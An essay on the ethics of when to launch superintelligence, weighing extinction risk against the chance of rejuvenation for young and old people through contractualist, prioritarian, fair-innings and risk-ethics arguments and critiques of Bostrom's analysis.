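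Equal worth is more persuasive as a claim about wrongdoing. The law treats the murder of an 80-year-old as seriously as the murder of a 20-year-old, and nearly everyone thinks it should. In *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan calls this the equal wrongness thesis. If a company launches a system that kills everyone, it arguably wrongs the 80-year-old as gravely as the 20-year-old. If only years of life counted, an ageing country would also have less reason to avoid extinction than a young country with the same population, which is hard to accept.

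But two people can be wronged equally and lose different amounts. An arsonist who burns down one neighbour's house and another's shed violates the rights of both, but only the first loses a home. Equal worth is a strong reason not to let the 80-year-old's death count for little when someone decides whether a launch is permissible at all, but it is no reason to think that she and the 20-year-old have the same amount at stake.

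### Complaints against a launch and against waiting

Contractualists start from what each person could object to. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. We compare the strongest complaint against permitting the act with the strongest complaint against forbidding it. Complaints belong to individuals, so many small ones don't add up to a large one.

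When people face a risk, it is unclear whether to measure their complaints by their prospects beforehand or by what happens to them. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) describes a virus that will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. The first saves all of them but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about a thousand will die. Judged by outcomes (ex post), a child who dies has a much stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, which favours the first vaccine. Judged by prospects (ex ante), a 0.1% chance of death is a smaller burden than a certain paralysed leg, so the second vaccine is better for every child.

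Frick defends the ex ante answer, which is appealing because any parent choosing for one child would pick the second vaccine. Scanlon originally held that a low probability of harm doesn't weaken a complaint, though it affects how careful people have to be. On that view, someone on the ground whom a falling plane might kill would have a stronger complaint than any passenger who had to take the train instead, which seems to rule out aviation. Scanlon later moved away from this view. Aaron James, in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), defends judging complaints by people's prospects and argues that this need not turn contractualism into ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

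Rüger argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that the ex ante view has far-reaching implications that contractualists would find very hard to accept, and that they should judge complaints ex post. One common worry is that the view's verdict can change when we learn who the victims would be. If a gene test showed in advance which thousand children the second vaccine would fail, each of them would have a full-strength complaint, and the ex ante view would switch to the first vaccine, although the same number would die either way. Extinction avoids this particular problem because we already know that everyone would die if the launch fails.

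The choice between the two views makes little difference to the complaint against a launch. Everyone faces the same probability of extinction, so judging complaints ex ante shrinks them all by the same proportion, and the 20-year-old's is more than six times as large as the 80-year-old's on either view.

The choice matters for the complaint against waiting, because the probabilities there depend on age. Suppose a successful launch would bring a very long life, and the extinction risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth of what remains each year. If the launch comes in 17 years, the date that suits the 20-year-old best, her chance of being alive after a successful launch is about 96%, compared with 90% if it comes today. The 80-year-old's chance falls from 90% to about 10%. Ex ante, the 80-year-old's complaint against waiting is more than ten times as large as the 20-year-old's complaint against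 launching today. The argument may therefore work against the young if the medicine is as good as Bostrom assumes and arrives at once. If the medicine would come too late for the 80-year-old, she has almost no complaint against waiting, and the 20-year-old's complaint is the strongest one left.

The ex post view has trouble with this comparison. An 80-year-old who dies while waiting could complain that she missed centuries of life. If probability doesn't shrink complaints, hers is just as large when rejuvenation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of working as when it was nearly certain. The size of her complaint would then depend on the most optimistic medical forecast anyone could make, which seems a strong reason to judge this case by people's prospects.

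Steuwer, in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, proposes a third approach, which discounts complaints for objective risk, where the outcome really is open, but not for epistemic risk, where we merely don't know it. At the moment of launch, the 10% looks largely epistemic, because the finished system may already be built in a way that will kill everyone or in a way that won't, and we don't know which. If that's right, on Steuwer's approach everyone would have a full-strength complaint against launching a system that was in fact dangerous, however small the risk seemed at the time. For a launch decades away, the outcome also depends on research that nobody has done yet, so more of the risk may be objective.

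The ex ante view also affects what people can ask for before any launch. *If Contractualism, Then AMF* compares claims on charitable money. A mosquito net from the Against Malaria Foundation greatly improves the prospects of a child in a malarial region, whereas a typical project to prevent extinction changes each person's chance of survival by a minuscule amount, so nobody has much of a claim to it. A decision to launch at a 10% risk is very different, because it takes six expected years from each 20-year-old. S. D. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, thinks the ex ante view picks out important considerations but can't supply a complete ethics of risk. He is concerned with the conflict between saving the people most at risk and saving the greater number. In this case the old are most at risk from ordinary causes, while the young have the most years to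 lose from AI.

### Whether the young get a fair exchange

Adding up everyone's expected gains and losses can hide who bears the losses. *Risk Ethics* explains that maximising expected utility is impersonal, so a large enough gain to one person can always justify a loss to another. On this approach, it also makes no moral difference whether someone takes a risk herself or imposes it on someone else for the same purpose. In lecture slides from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, Hansson lists as a myth the idea that risk decisions should weigh total risks against total benefits.

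Hansson's alternative, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), begins with each person's prima facie right not to be exposed to risk. Others may override this right only if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but most people are better off than they would be if nobody could drive.

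If a launch carries a 10% risk of extinction, success has to add a ninth to a person's remaining years for her to break even. That is 6.6 years for the 20-year-old, 3.6 for the 50-year-old and about one for the 80-year-old. At a 50% risk, success has to double everyone's remaining years. If success made every year better but added none, it would have to make life about 11% better at a 10% risk, at every age. The same percentage gain in quality of life would therefore benefit young and old equally, while a fixed number of extra years would strongly favor the old.

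Whether the 20-year-old gets an advantage also depends on the alternative. Compared with never launching, launching at a 10% risk would leave her far ahead, even if the treatment only halved the speed of ageing. Compared with launching in 17 years, launching today lowers her chance of reaching the new medicine by about 6 percentage points. If waiting is possible, a defender of an early launch who compares it with never launching makes it look better than it is. Hansson's condition would then require a reason other than her own advantage for giving her the earlier date.

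It is also misleading to call this an exchange, because the 20-year-old and the 80-year-old don't endanger each other, as drivers do. A few firms and governments endanger them both. The closest thing to an exchange between the ages would be a practice in which each generation accepts some danger while young for the sake of the old, then benefits when it is old. An American who is 80 now was about 16 during the Cuban missile crisis, so her generation has already lived through one risk of general catastrophe that it didn't choose. But that risk wasn't part of any bargain with people born in 2006, and a failed launch would kill today's 20-year-old before they could be repaid in old age.

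### Nobody can swap places

The employer with the dangerous machine can rotate the workers, put a guard on the side where one might lose a hand, or pay that worker more. The rescue cases in moral philosophy also differ somewhat from extinction, because in those cases saving one person means letting another die. John Broome has argued that when people have unequal claims to such a rescue, fairness may call for a lottery with unequal chances. No lottery could give the 20-year-old a 5% risk and the 80-year-old a 15% risk of dying in the same extinction, because whatever lowers the risk for one lowers it by the same amount for the other.

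This makes Harris's examples somewhat less troubling. Counting the 20-year-old's loss as larger doesn't mean that anyone passes over the 80-year-old for rescue, as the rescuers passed over the man with cancer. If her shorter prospects lead society to take less risk, she is safer too, though she may die waiting for the medicine.

It also matters that everyone would die together. A launch certain to kill one person in ten at random and rejuvenate everyone else would give each person the same prospects beforehand as a launch with a 10% chance of killing everyone. But the survivors would gain centuries of life through the deaths of others, and many people who would accept the gamble for themselves would be appalled by that. In an extinction no one gains from anyone's death, and the inequality that remains is in how much life each person had before it.

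Unequal stakes can therefore affect only what everyone shares: how much risk the world takes, when it launches the AI, who gets the benefits first, and whose agreement counts. One natural rule is that the risk shouldn't exceed anybody's break-even risk. The limit is then the lowest break-even risk, and whose that is depends on what the medicine does. Suppose success added 20 years to everyone's life, a gain Bostrom considers for his average person. The break-even risk would be about 25% for the 20-year-old and 68% for the 80-year-old, so the young would set the limit. If success only halved the speed of ageing, the old would set it, at about 25%. Either way, a risk just under the limit leaves somebody with almost no expected gain, so a fair level would have to be well below it.

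The waiting rule shows that the two ages have opposing interests in timing. Sharing the benefits is easier. If doctors can't treat everyone at once, treating the oldest first adds little risk for the young, because a 20-year-old is much less likely than an 80-year-old to die during a year's wait for the medicine. Consent is hardest, partly because many of the people with the most years to lose are too young to give it.

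### Whether the old could pay the young

If an early launch helps the old more than it harms the young, the old might be able to compensate the young. A court can order payment to the victims of an ordinary accident, but a failed launch leaves nobody alive to pay or be paid. Any compensation therefore has to come before the launch or after a successful one.

The payments would be very large. In the example above, launching today instead of in 17 years lowers the 20-year-old's chance of a very long life by about 6 percentage points. At Kniesner and Viscusi's wage-based figure for an 18-year-old, $6.1 million per statistical life, that loss is worth about $366,000. This is almost certainly too low, because the figure is based on tiny risks of losing an ordinary lifespan. There are also many more young people than old ones, so each 80-year-old would have to pay several of them, and few could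 afford it. If the launch failed soon after the payments, the young people would have had little time to spend the money.

Payment after success has a different weakness, which is that money might matter much less by then. An 80-year-old with centuries ahead of her could earn plenty and pay the 20-year-old back, but the 20-year-old would also lose the savings, houses and jobs that her elders would ordinarily pass on and would now keep. A promise of treatment for everyone, and limits on how long the old could keep what they own, might be worth more to her than cash.

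The most useful thing the old could fund is safety research. Lowering the extinction risk by one percentage point gives the 20-year-old about 0.6 expected years and the 80-year-old about 0.09, so the young get most of the benefit even though the reduction is the same for everyone. They benefit whether or not they trust the old to keep promises. The research also moves up the date when the young would want to launch.

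Compensation could also go from the young to the old, in return for a later launch. The young have decades of earnings ahead of them, and they could fund research on ageing and better care for people who are old now. The 80-year-old would get at least the care during the wait, however the wait ended. But this would be poor compensation for losing a large chance of rejuvenation, unless the research itself produced something close to rejuvenation.

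Economists sometimes count a policy as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never pay the compensation. An early launch might pass that test if enough people were old or ill, but a 20-year-old would still bear the extra risk. Her complaint gets weaker only if she actually receives the money, the promised treatment or the benefit of the safety research.

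## Whether the young or the old should get priority

If the old want an early launch, the young want a late one, and neither side can fully compensate the other, someone's interests have to give way. Prioritarianism, a general rule for such conflicts, gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is.

Suppose a doctor can give ten more years of life to one of two patients, who would otherwise die at 40 and at 80. If every year counts the same, it makes no difference whom she chooses. A prioritarian scores each life with a function that rises more slowly as lives get longer, such as the natural logarithm. Extending the shorter life from 40 to 50 then adds 0.22 to the total score, while extending the longer one from 80 to 90 adds 0.12. The longer-lived patient would need 20 more years to gain as much as the other gains from ten. A function that flattens faster gives more priority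 to the shorter life. If a life of L years scores −1/L, the ten years count 3.6 times as much for the patient who would die at 40.

Prioritarianism differs from the idea that extra years become less valuable to a person as she gets more of them. Bostrom explains the difference with money. A hundred dollars usually does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, which is one reason to favor the poor person. But suppose the rich person has run out of cash and needs a taxi home, so that the money would help both equally. A prioritarian would still give it to the poor person, because she is worse off overall.

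Bostrom argues that prioritarians should want an earlier launch than people who weigh everyone's interests equally. The worse off have less to lose from the gamble and more to gain, and the old or sick can't wait for better odds. This assumes that the old are among the worse off. Someone who would die at 40 is clearly worse off than someone who would die at 80, but it is less clear whether an 80-year-old with 9.4 years left is worse off than a 20-year-old who has had 60 fewer years of life.

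### Four ways to decide who is worse off

Bostrom considers four answers. The table applies them to the three Americans, using the 2024 life table and leaving AI out.

| Measure | Age 20 | Age 50 | Age 80 | Effect on the preferred launch date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years left | 59.7 | 32.0 | 9.4 | Earlier |
| Years already had | 20 | 50 | 80 | Later |
| Average age at death | 79.7 | 82.0 | 89.4 | Later on these figures, earlier according to Bostrom |
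| Years missing from a full life of 70 | 50 | 20 | 0 | Much later |

If having few years left makes a person badly off, prioritarians give extra weight to the old. The old have reason to want an early launch, so the best date for everyone together becomes earlier. If having had few years makes a person badly off, the young get the extra weight and the date becomes later. Bostrom adds that it might not become late enough to make a prioritarian favour waiting overall, because sick and poor people of every age also count as badly off and have reasons to want an early launch.

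The measure based on total lifespan is harder to apply. An 80-year-old has already survived everything that kills people earlier, which raises her expected age at death, but a child has decades of medical progress ahead. Bostrom expects this progress to matter more in rich countries. If recent gains in life expectancy continue, he thinks people around 80 will have the shortest total lifespans, with both the young and the very oldest living longer. Since far more people are under 80 than over it, he concludes that this measure also favours an early launch.

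The life table doesn't support him if death rates stay at their 2024 levels. At those rates, the 20-year-old would die at 79.7 on average and the 80-year-old at 89.4, so the 20-year-old has the shorter life. Progress would have to add almost ten years to her life to reverse this. That could happen over sixty years, but Olshansky and colleagues found that gains in life expectancy in the longest-lived countries have slowed since 1990. It is therefore uncertain whether the young or the old are worse off on this measure.

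Suppose that 15 years from now, without superintelligence, doctors could extend the life of anyone still alive to 200. The 20-year-old would then live to nearly 200 on average, and the 80-year-old to about 107, because only 17% of 80-year-olds survive another 15 years. The old would be far worse off, and Bostrom notes that giving them priority would favour launching superintelligence before they die.

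His last measure treats a life as complete at about 70, so dying earlier is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. Without AI, a 20-year-old can expect to live about 47 of the 50 years between 20 and 70, since most Americans reach 70. If she kept the body of a healthy 20-year-old, she could expect about 49. If only those 50 years count, a launch today is worth it for her at an extinction risk below about 4%. The threshold is 96% if all the years after 70 count too. An 80-year-old has nothing to lose or gain on this measure, except that her remaining years might be better.

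Bostrom rejects the idea that a life is complete at about 70. He thinks people find it plausible because old age now usually brings illness, loneliness and pain, which make a longer old age look unattractive. If success restored people's health and kept their friends and families alive too, he sees no reason why years would stop being valuable after the seventieth. Very old people mostly want to live longer even in their present health. When researchers returned after a year to the hospital patients aged 80 and over mentioned earlier, the survivors were even less willing to give up time for better health.

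This is a good argument that a year at 90 could be as valuable to the person living it as a year at 30. But someone could accept that and still think a person who has never reached 30 should come first.

### One dose for a 10-year-old or a 20-year-old

Bostrom also argues against counting the years people have already lived. In his example, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old share a genetic condition that will kill each of them at 30. There is one dose of a treatment, and whoever gets it will live to 50. If years already lived matter, the 10-year-old has the stronger claim. Bostrom finds this implausible and thinks their claims are equal, or that the 20-year-old's is perhaps stronger because she has fewer years left.

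He seems right about this case. Either person would die at 30 without the dose, and so would have had the same amount of life. The 10-year-old has had fewer years so far only because she was born later. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* argues more generally that priority to the young depends on the age at which people will die without help, and that their present age matters only as a clue to that. For example, many people would choose to give a 40-year-old five more years over giving a 70-year-old six.

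But a failed launch would kill everyone on the same day, and so at different ages. A better comparison is a case by the philosopher Greg Bognar, which Adler, Ferranna and colleagues use to introduce their work in *Fair innings?* (2021). A doctor has one dose of a drug and two patients, aged 20 and 70. Either patient would live ten more healthy years with the drug and would die without it. The benefit is the same, so the only reason to choose between them is how long each has already lived. Many people would choose the 20-year-old.

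Bostrom's case therefore defeats the idea that a person's present age matters in itself, but the young could still say of a failed launch that dying at 20 is a worse fate than dying at 80.

### Fair innings

Health economists and philosophers call the most familiar version of this idea "fair innings", after a cricketer's turn at batting. In John Harris's version, from *The Value of Life*, everyone should have an equal chance to reach a certain age. Years after that are a bonus, which society may take away when necessary to help others reach that age. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, says the threshold was about 70 when Harris wrote in 1985 and is perhaps 80 now.

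Twelve years later, the economist Alan Williams took up the idea in *Intergenerational Equity* (1997). He describes a common feeling that everyone is entitled to a normal span of health, so that anyone who falls short has been cheated and anyone who goes beyond it is living on borrowed time. He thought that dying in old age while still wanting to live is a misfortune, but that only an early death is a tragedy. *One and done?* recounts that he included himself among the elderly people he asked to accept less spending on their health. He proposed giving more weight to years gained by people who would otherwise have less than a fair innings, rather than setting a cut-off.

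A threshold of 70 gives the 20-year-old and the 50-year-old priority in the timing of a launch and treats the 80-year-old's remaining years as a bonus. This is mostly a reason to wait, because a failed launch would deprive billions of people of a normal lifespan. But it also gives some young people a strong claim to an early launch. At current death rates, about 15% of American 20-year-olds will die before 65, and new medicine might save many of them. On this view, those who already know they are dying have the strongest claim to an early launch, ahead of any healthy 80-year-old.

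A sharp threshold is hard to defend, because a 69-year-old would count as cheated and a 71-year-old as satisfied, though their lives are almost the same length. Williams's gradual weights avoid this problem. A less familiar difficulty is that a successful launch would change what counts as a normal lifespan. Bostrom points out that if people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably rise to match. An 80-year-old who died a year before the launch would then have fallen over 400 years short. A defender could reply that the normal lifespan is the one people had when she lived, so she wasn't cheated. That seems reasonable, but it makes the view little help with a choice that decides what the normal lifespan will be.

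It is also unclear how many people accept the idea. *Value judgment of health interventions from different perspectives* reports that when studies asked people to choose between imaginary patients, their preferences fitted fair innings best. Next came proportional shortfall, which measures how badly off people are by the share of their remaining healthy years that an illness takes. If extinction takes everything, that share is 100% at every age, so proportional shortfall gives neither the young nor the old priority. But *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?* reports that people who were asked to discuss who should get treatment during the pandemic rejected fair innings throughout. They found it arbitrary and unfair, and said that old people's lives mattered too. People may judge differently when choosing between imaginary patients than when defending a policy for real hospitals.

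Doctors' organisations disagreed as well. *Systemising triage*, a comparison of COVID-19 guidelines, found that only a few suggested giving younger patients priority. The Australian and New Zealand Intensive Care Society would put younger patients first when patients ranked similarly on medical grounds. The Canadian Medical Association and Pakistan's National Bioethics Committee made similar suggestions, while Belgium's bioethics committee and Spain's health ministry explicitly rejected the idea. The Spanish ministry considered it a violation of equal human dignity.

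### Complete lives

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, propose a more elaborate system for allocating resources such as donated organs and vaccines. They object to a lottery because it would give the same chance to someone who could gain 40 years and someone who could gain four months. They also object to simply treating the youngest first, because that would send most resources to babies. They think a 20-year-old's death is worse than a two-month-old's, because the 20-year-old has a developed personality and unfinished plans, and others have put years of care and education into her.

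The "complete lives system" combines five principles. It favours people who haven't yet lived a complete life, people with a good prognosis, and choices that save more lives. It uses lotteries to decide between people with roughly equal claims, and only in a public health emergency does it give priority to workers whom others need in order to survive. Under this system, people aged roughly 15 to 40 have the best chance of treatment, while babies and old people have a much lower one. A 20-year-old's chance is near the highest, a 50-year-old's is lower, and an 80-year-old's is near the lowest.

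Putting a 20-year-old ahead of a five-year-old is hard to reconcile with the system's own principle, since the five-year-old has had less life and also needs help to complete it. In *Standing By Our Principles* (2010), Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel defend the system against Kerstein and Bognar, who would give priority to the sickest patients, take quality of life into account, and justify the preference for adolescents over babies differently. Persad and colleagues had argued in 2009 that giving a scarce liver to the sickest patient now is unfair to someone whose disease will be just as bad later. The same argument is a reason not to let the 80-year-old's urgency decide the launch date, because in sixty years today's 20-year-old will be just as close to an ordinary death.

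The system also lets countries define a complete life differently. That works for organs, which hospitals mostly allocate within a country, but a launch would affect every country at once. Persad and colleagues call it premature to use the system for health care as a whole. Their reasons for favouring the young are still relevant to a launch, but the system includes no method for calculating how much risk or delay those reasons would justify.

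### How much more safety is worth at 20

Adler and colleagues quantify the conflict by modeling the value of safety at each age. Each person in the model has an age, a chance of surviving each year, and an income for each year she survives. She spends her income in the year she earns it, and her lifetime well-being is the sum of what that spending is worth to her each year. Adler and colleagues calculate how much society gains, per unit of risk reduced, from slightly lowering one person's chance of dying this year.

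They compare three rules. Under the utilitarian rule, the gain is her expected lifetime well-being if she survives the year, minus her lifetime well-being if she dies in it. Ex ante prioritarianism multiplies this gain by a weight that shrinks as her expected lifetime well-being grows. Ex post prioritarianism uses a function like the logarithm in the doctor's example to score each length of life she might have, then averages the scores.

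Adler and colleagues prove that both prioritarian rules favour the young more than the utilitarian rule does, as long as the young and old person have the same incomes and death rates at each age. Even if saving either person would produce the same well-being, the prioritarian rules put the young person first, as in Bognar's case. The utilitarian rule can favour the older person if incomes rise steeply with age, because she is certain to have reached her best-paid years, while a younger person might die before reaching them. Cost-benefit analysis, which relies on what people would pay for safety, doesn't have to favour the young either.

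In calculations using American death rates and incomes for people at five income levels, the value of safety fell with age under all three rules. The utilitarian rule put a higher value on saving richer people, while prioritarian rules with a strong priority put a higher value on saving poorer ones. With a moderate priority, the value was almost the same at every income. In cost-benefit analysis, the corresponding figure was generally over 20 times as high for someone near the top of the income range as for someone near the bottom. In this model, moderate prioritarianism therefore gives priority to the young but not to the rich, which is what many people say they want.

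A simplified version of the calculation shows what the rules imply for the three Americans. It values every year of life equally and treats each person's average age at death as certain. Moderate priority uses the logarithm, and strong priority uses −1/L.

| Value of a small reduction in risk, relative to age 80 | Age 20 | Age 50 | Age 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian | 6.4 | 3.4 | 1 |
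| Ex ante prioritarian, moderate | 7.1 | 3.7 | 1 |
| Ex ante prioritarian, strong | 8.0 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Ex post prioritarian, moderate | 12.4 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Ex post prioritarian, strong | 28.5 | 5.9 | 1 |

Giving priority to the worse off hardly changes the comparison between young and old if we judge ex ante, by how long people can expect to live, because the 20-year-old can expect to die at about 80 and the 80-year-old at about 89. It changes the comparison a great deal if we judge ex post, by how long people actually live, because the 20-year-old might die at 20.

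The same scoring can include the benefits of a launch. For the 20-year-old, moderate ex post priority lowers the highest extinction risk worth taking for immediate full rejuvenation from 96% to about 63%, and strong priority lowers it to about 21%. For the 80-year-old, it falls much less, from 99% to about 96% and 88%. This is a problem for Bostrom's claim that priority to the worse off is a reason to hurry. The claim works if the worse off are people with few years left, but if they are people whose lives turn out to be short, the worst result is a failed launch that kills the young.

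Neither way of applying priority is fully satisfactory. An ex post rule can forbid a launch that everyone alive would choose for the sake of their own expected well-being. An ex ante rule avoids this, but Adler and colleagues point out that it violates another plausible requirement, stochastic dominance. Roughly, this requires us to prefer one policy to another if, for every level of outcome, it gives a better chance of doing at least that well. Adler's *Risk, Death, and Well-Being* (2025) defends utilitarianism and ex post prioritarianism as ways of regulating fatal risks, and discusses ex ante prioritarianism as an alternative.

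All three rules also count people one at a time, so eight billion separate deaths count the same as eight billion deaths in an extinction. Anyone who thinks the extinction is worse needs a reason from outside the model.

### Everyone who is 80 was once 20

The American philosopher Norman Daniels gave the usual reply to the objection that giving the young priority discriminates against the old. He argued that age differs from race or sex because everyone goes through every age. A hospital that always puts 20-year-olds ahead of 80-year-olds treats each person well when she is young and badly when she is old, so everybody gets the same treatment over a whole life. Daniels adds that a prudent person who had to spread a fixed amount of health care over her own life would choose to have more of it early, since that improves her chance of growing old. Persad and colleagues use this defence and add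 that everyone who is 65 now was once 25.

Daniels treats fairness between age groups and fairness between generations as separate problems. In *Age rationing and prudential lifespan account in Norman Daniels’ Just health*, Brauer (2008) explains that Daniels allows unequal benefits for different age groups but holds that people born in different years should get roughly equal benefits for what they put in. She argues that the two problems are more closely connected than Daniels first thought, and that this affects which we should solve first.

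Other philosophers doubt that whole lives are all that matters. Dennis McKerlie, in *Justice Between the Young and the Old* (2013), argues that we should also give priority to people who are badly off at a particular time of life, even if the rest of their lives went well. His argument supports the 80-year-old's claim to an early launch if she is ill or in pain. Juliana Bidadanure, in *Justice Across Ages* (2021), accepts much of Daniels's approach but adds that the young and the old should be able to treat one another as equals now. She objects to one age group dominating another, even if everyone gets a turn in both groups.

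Daniels's defence fails for a launch because a launch happens only once. Under the hospital's rule, the 20-year-old will be at the back of the queue herself when she is 80. But if the launch is in 2026, people born in 1946 will be 80 and people born in 2006 will be 20, so no one can gain from the priority when young and lose from it when old. If the world waits 27 years for the sake of today's 20-year-olds, today's 80-year-olds bear the whole loss, without having had a similar benefit when they were young.

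A hospital has a smaller version of this problem when it first adopts a rule favoring the young. People who are already old get lower priority without ever having benefited from the rule. After about sixty years, nearly everyone has been favored when young and given lower priority when old. An AI launch happens once, so the rule would apply only to the people alive at the time, and the old among them would never have benefited from it.

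One might rescue the argument by imagining a planner who doesn't know which generation she belongs to. Suppose she is equally likely to be 20, 50 or 80, and that the extinction risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Under the timing model used earlier, her best launch date is about eight years from now. That is five years later than the 80-year-old wants, but seven years earlier than the 50-year-old wants and 19 years earlier than the 20-year-old does. But she is now choosing between different people's interests rather than planning prudently for her own life, and an 80-year-old who dies during the eight years can't make up for the lost years at another age.

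The 80-year-old can't object that giving weight to short lives ignores her own youth, because she has already had it, and a failed launch would take most of the 20-year-old's youth. Daniels's argument doesn't support this point, which rests on comparing how much life each person gets in total.

### Illness and poverty

Age is only one source of disadvantage. A 20-year-old with an illness that will kill her in three years is worse off than a healthy 80-year-old on all four of Bostrom's measures. She has fewer years left, has lived fewer, will die younger, and is much further from a full life of 70 years. Her interest in an early launch therefore gets extra weight on each measure. A prioritarian argument for hurrying is more likely to succeed for people like her than for the old in general.

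Groups with shorter lives pose a different problem, because they have a claim to priority but fewer years at stake. At age 20, American Indians and Alaska Natives can expect to live about 14 fewer years than Asian Americans. If only years count, protecting a 20-year-old American Indian or Alaska Native from a given risk is worth 79% as much as protecting an Asian American of the same age. Moderate ex post priority raises this to 88% and strong priority to 94%. Many people will find anything below 100% unacceptable for two citizens of the same age.

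Bostrom uses the gap in life expectancy between rich and poor countries to support an early launch. At birth, the gap between the richest and poorest countries can be more than 25 years. He grants that it shrinks a lot when one compares the years that people now alive have left, because poor countries have younger populations, but he says that people in poor countries still have fewer years left. He gives no figures for the years left in different countries.

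Figures from the United Nations, his source for the world average, suggest otherwise. His method for that average, subtracting the median age from life expectancy at birth, gives these rounded results for five countries:

| Country | Life expectancy at birth | Median age | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nigeria | 54 | 18 | 36 |
| Ethiopia | 67 | 19 | 48 |
| India | 72 | 28 | 44 |
| United States | 79 | 38 | 41 |
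| Japan | 85 | 49 | 36 |

By this rough measure, the typical Ethiopian and the typical Indian have more years left than the typical American or Japanese person. Nigeria, which has one of the lowest life expectancies in the world, ties with Japan. The subtraction also understates the years left in countries where many children die, since an 18-year-old has already survived childhood. If one Nigerian in eight dies before age 15, the typical Nigerian has about 44 years left, more than the typical American. An average over people of every age in each country might differ somewhat, but it is unlikely to support a general rule that people in poor countries have fewer years left.

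That weakens one prioritarian argument for hurrying, though others remain. At any given age, people in poor countries are more likely than people in rich countries to die during a delay. Success could also improve their lives more, if the benefits reached them.

Comparing the length of whole lives also gives the opposite result. A typical Nigerian of 18 can expect to die in her early sixties, and a typical Japanese person of 49 in the mid-eighties. If the worse off are those who get less life in total, the Nigerian has the stronger claim to priority. A failed launch would also kill her at 18, so for a prioritarian who judges by how long people actually live, extinction would be especially bad in the poorest countries, where many people are young.

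## Children, future people and who decides

Every launch date worked out so far suits a person who cares only about living as long as possible, and few people are like that. An 80-year-old whose own interests favour a launch in three years may want to wait thirty because she has grandchildren or wants humanity to have a future. Bostrom also mentions less admirable reasons why people's wishes can differ from their interests. They may want superintelligence sooner for profit, glory or influence, misunderstand what is good for them, or give whatever answer sounds respectable.

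### Whether love between the generations cancels out

Care for grandchildren favours a later launch and care for grandparents favours an earlier one, and Bostrom expects the two to be "roughly a wash". He sees no clear pattern among friends either, because the very old have outlived many of theirs and the very young haven't met many people yet.

This argument assumes that equal care moves the dates by the same amount in both directions. The table uses the family from the earlier examples to test this assumption: a grandmother of 80, her daughter of 50 and her grandson of 20. In this example, the extinction risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and success immediately brings a very long life.

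| Best wait in years | Age 20 | Age 50 | Age 80 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody cares about the others | 27 | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| Each counts both relatives' survival at half their own | 11 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Younger relatives count fully, older ones at a quarter | 15 | 15 | 8 | 13 |
| Younger relatives count fully, older ones not at all | 27 | 18 | 8 | 18 |

Equal care brings this family's average preferred launch date forward by six years, because each year of waiting reduces the grandmother's chance of living to the launch far more than her grandson's. Once he counts her chance as well as his own, hers mostly determines the date he prefers.

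But care between generations probably isn't equal. Most people would expect a grandmother to give up more for her grandson than he would for her. The average date moves later only when nearly all the care runs from old to young, so the total effect could be zero at some point between that and equal care. Bostrom's conclusion may therefore be about right, though not because the generations care equally about each other.

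The result also depends on the medicine arriving in time. If rejuvenation comes ten years after the launch, the grandmother will probably not live to receive it, so her grandson has much less reason to hurry for her sake. She still has a reason to wait for his sake, so when the medicine comes late, love for relatives is mostly a reason to delay.

### What people say they want

Haggstrom doubts that ordinary people would recognise their wishes in any of these calculations. He imagines asking average people what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He expects them to ask rudely what he has been smoking rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. This is a guess about other people, and at least one reader disagreed, replying that a 1% risk would be acceptable and that 20% deserved serious thought.

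Pollsters have asked separately about the danger from AI and about longer lives. In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that 64% wanted either no superhuman AI until it had been shown to be safe and controllable, or none ever. In 2013 Pew Research Center asked 2,012 American adults whether they would want treatments that slowed ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. 38% said yes and 56% said no.

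Neither poll asked people to weigh the risk against the gain, and overall percentages can't show whether 20-year-olds and 80-year-olds answer differently. To test the self-interest theory, a poll would have to state the risk, the gain and the length of the wait, and offer the same choice to people of every age. If it doesn't state the risk, it can't distinguish an 80-year-old who opposes a launch because she thinks it has a 50% chance of killing everyone from one who would refuse at 1%.

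The Pew result may also be a poor guide to what people would do if the medicine existed. The question described a longer life, not a return to youth, and many people probably pictured more years of frailty. Societies already spend heavily on treating the diseases of old age. But a commenter on Bostrom's paper points out that some people object to the goal itself. Someone who thinks pursuing immortality is hubris might find a successful launch almost as unwelcome as a failed one, and safety research would not change her mind.

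### Whether only people now alive count

Bostrom's calculations leave out people who don't exist yet, and his critics attacked this more than anything else in the paper. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that a count of healthy years also leaves out things existing people want, such as happy lives for their children, the survival of the world, and perhaps a world they understand. He added that the comparison with surgery ignores the patient's own wishes, as if a planner could decide for her when to operate.

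Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethics, or one party in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which each moral theory gets influence according to how plausible it is. Working out what each theory implies on its own is standard practice in philosophy, and he had done so for the impersonal view in earlier papers. Kulveit's patient can make the final decision and still want an analysis to inform it.

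Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where this exchange took place, compared the paper's approach to advising someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't care whether they kill others. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality and probably driven humanity extinct.

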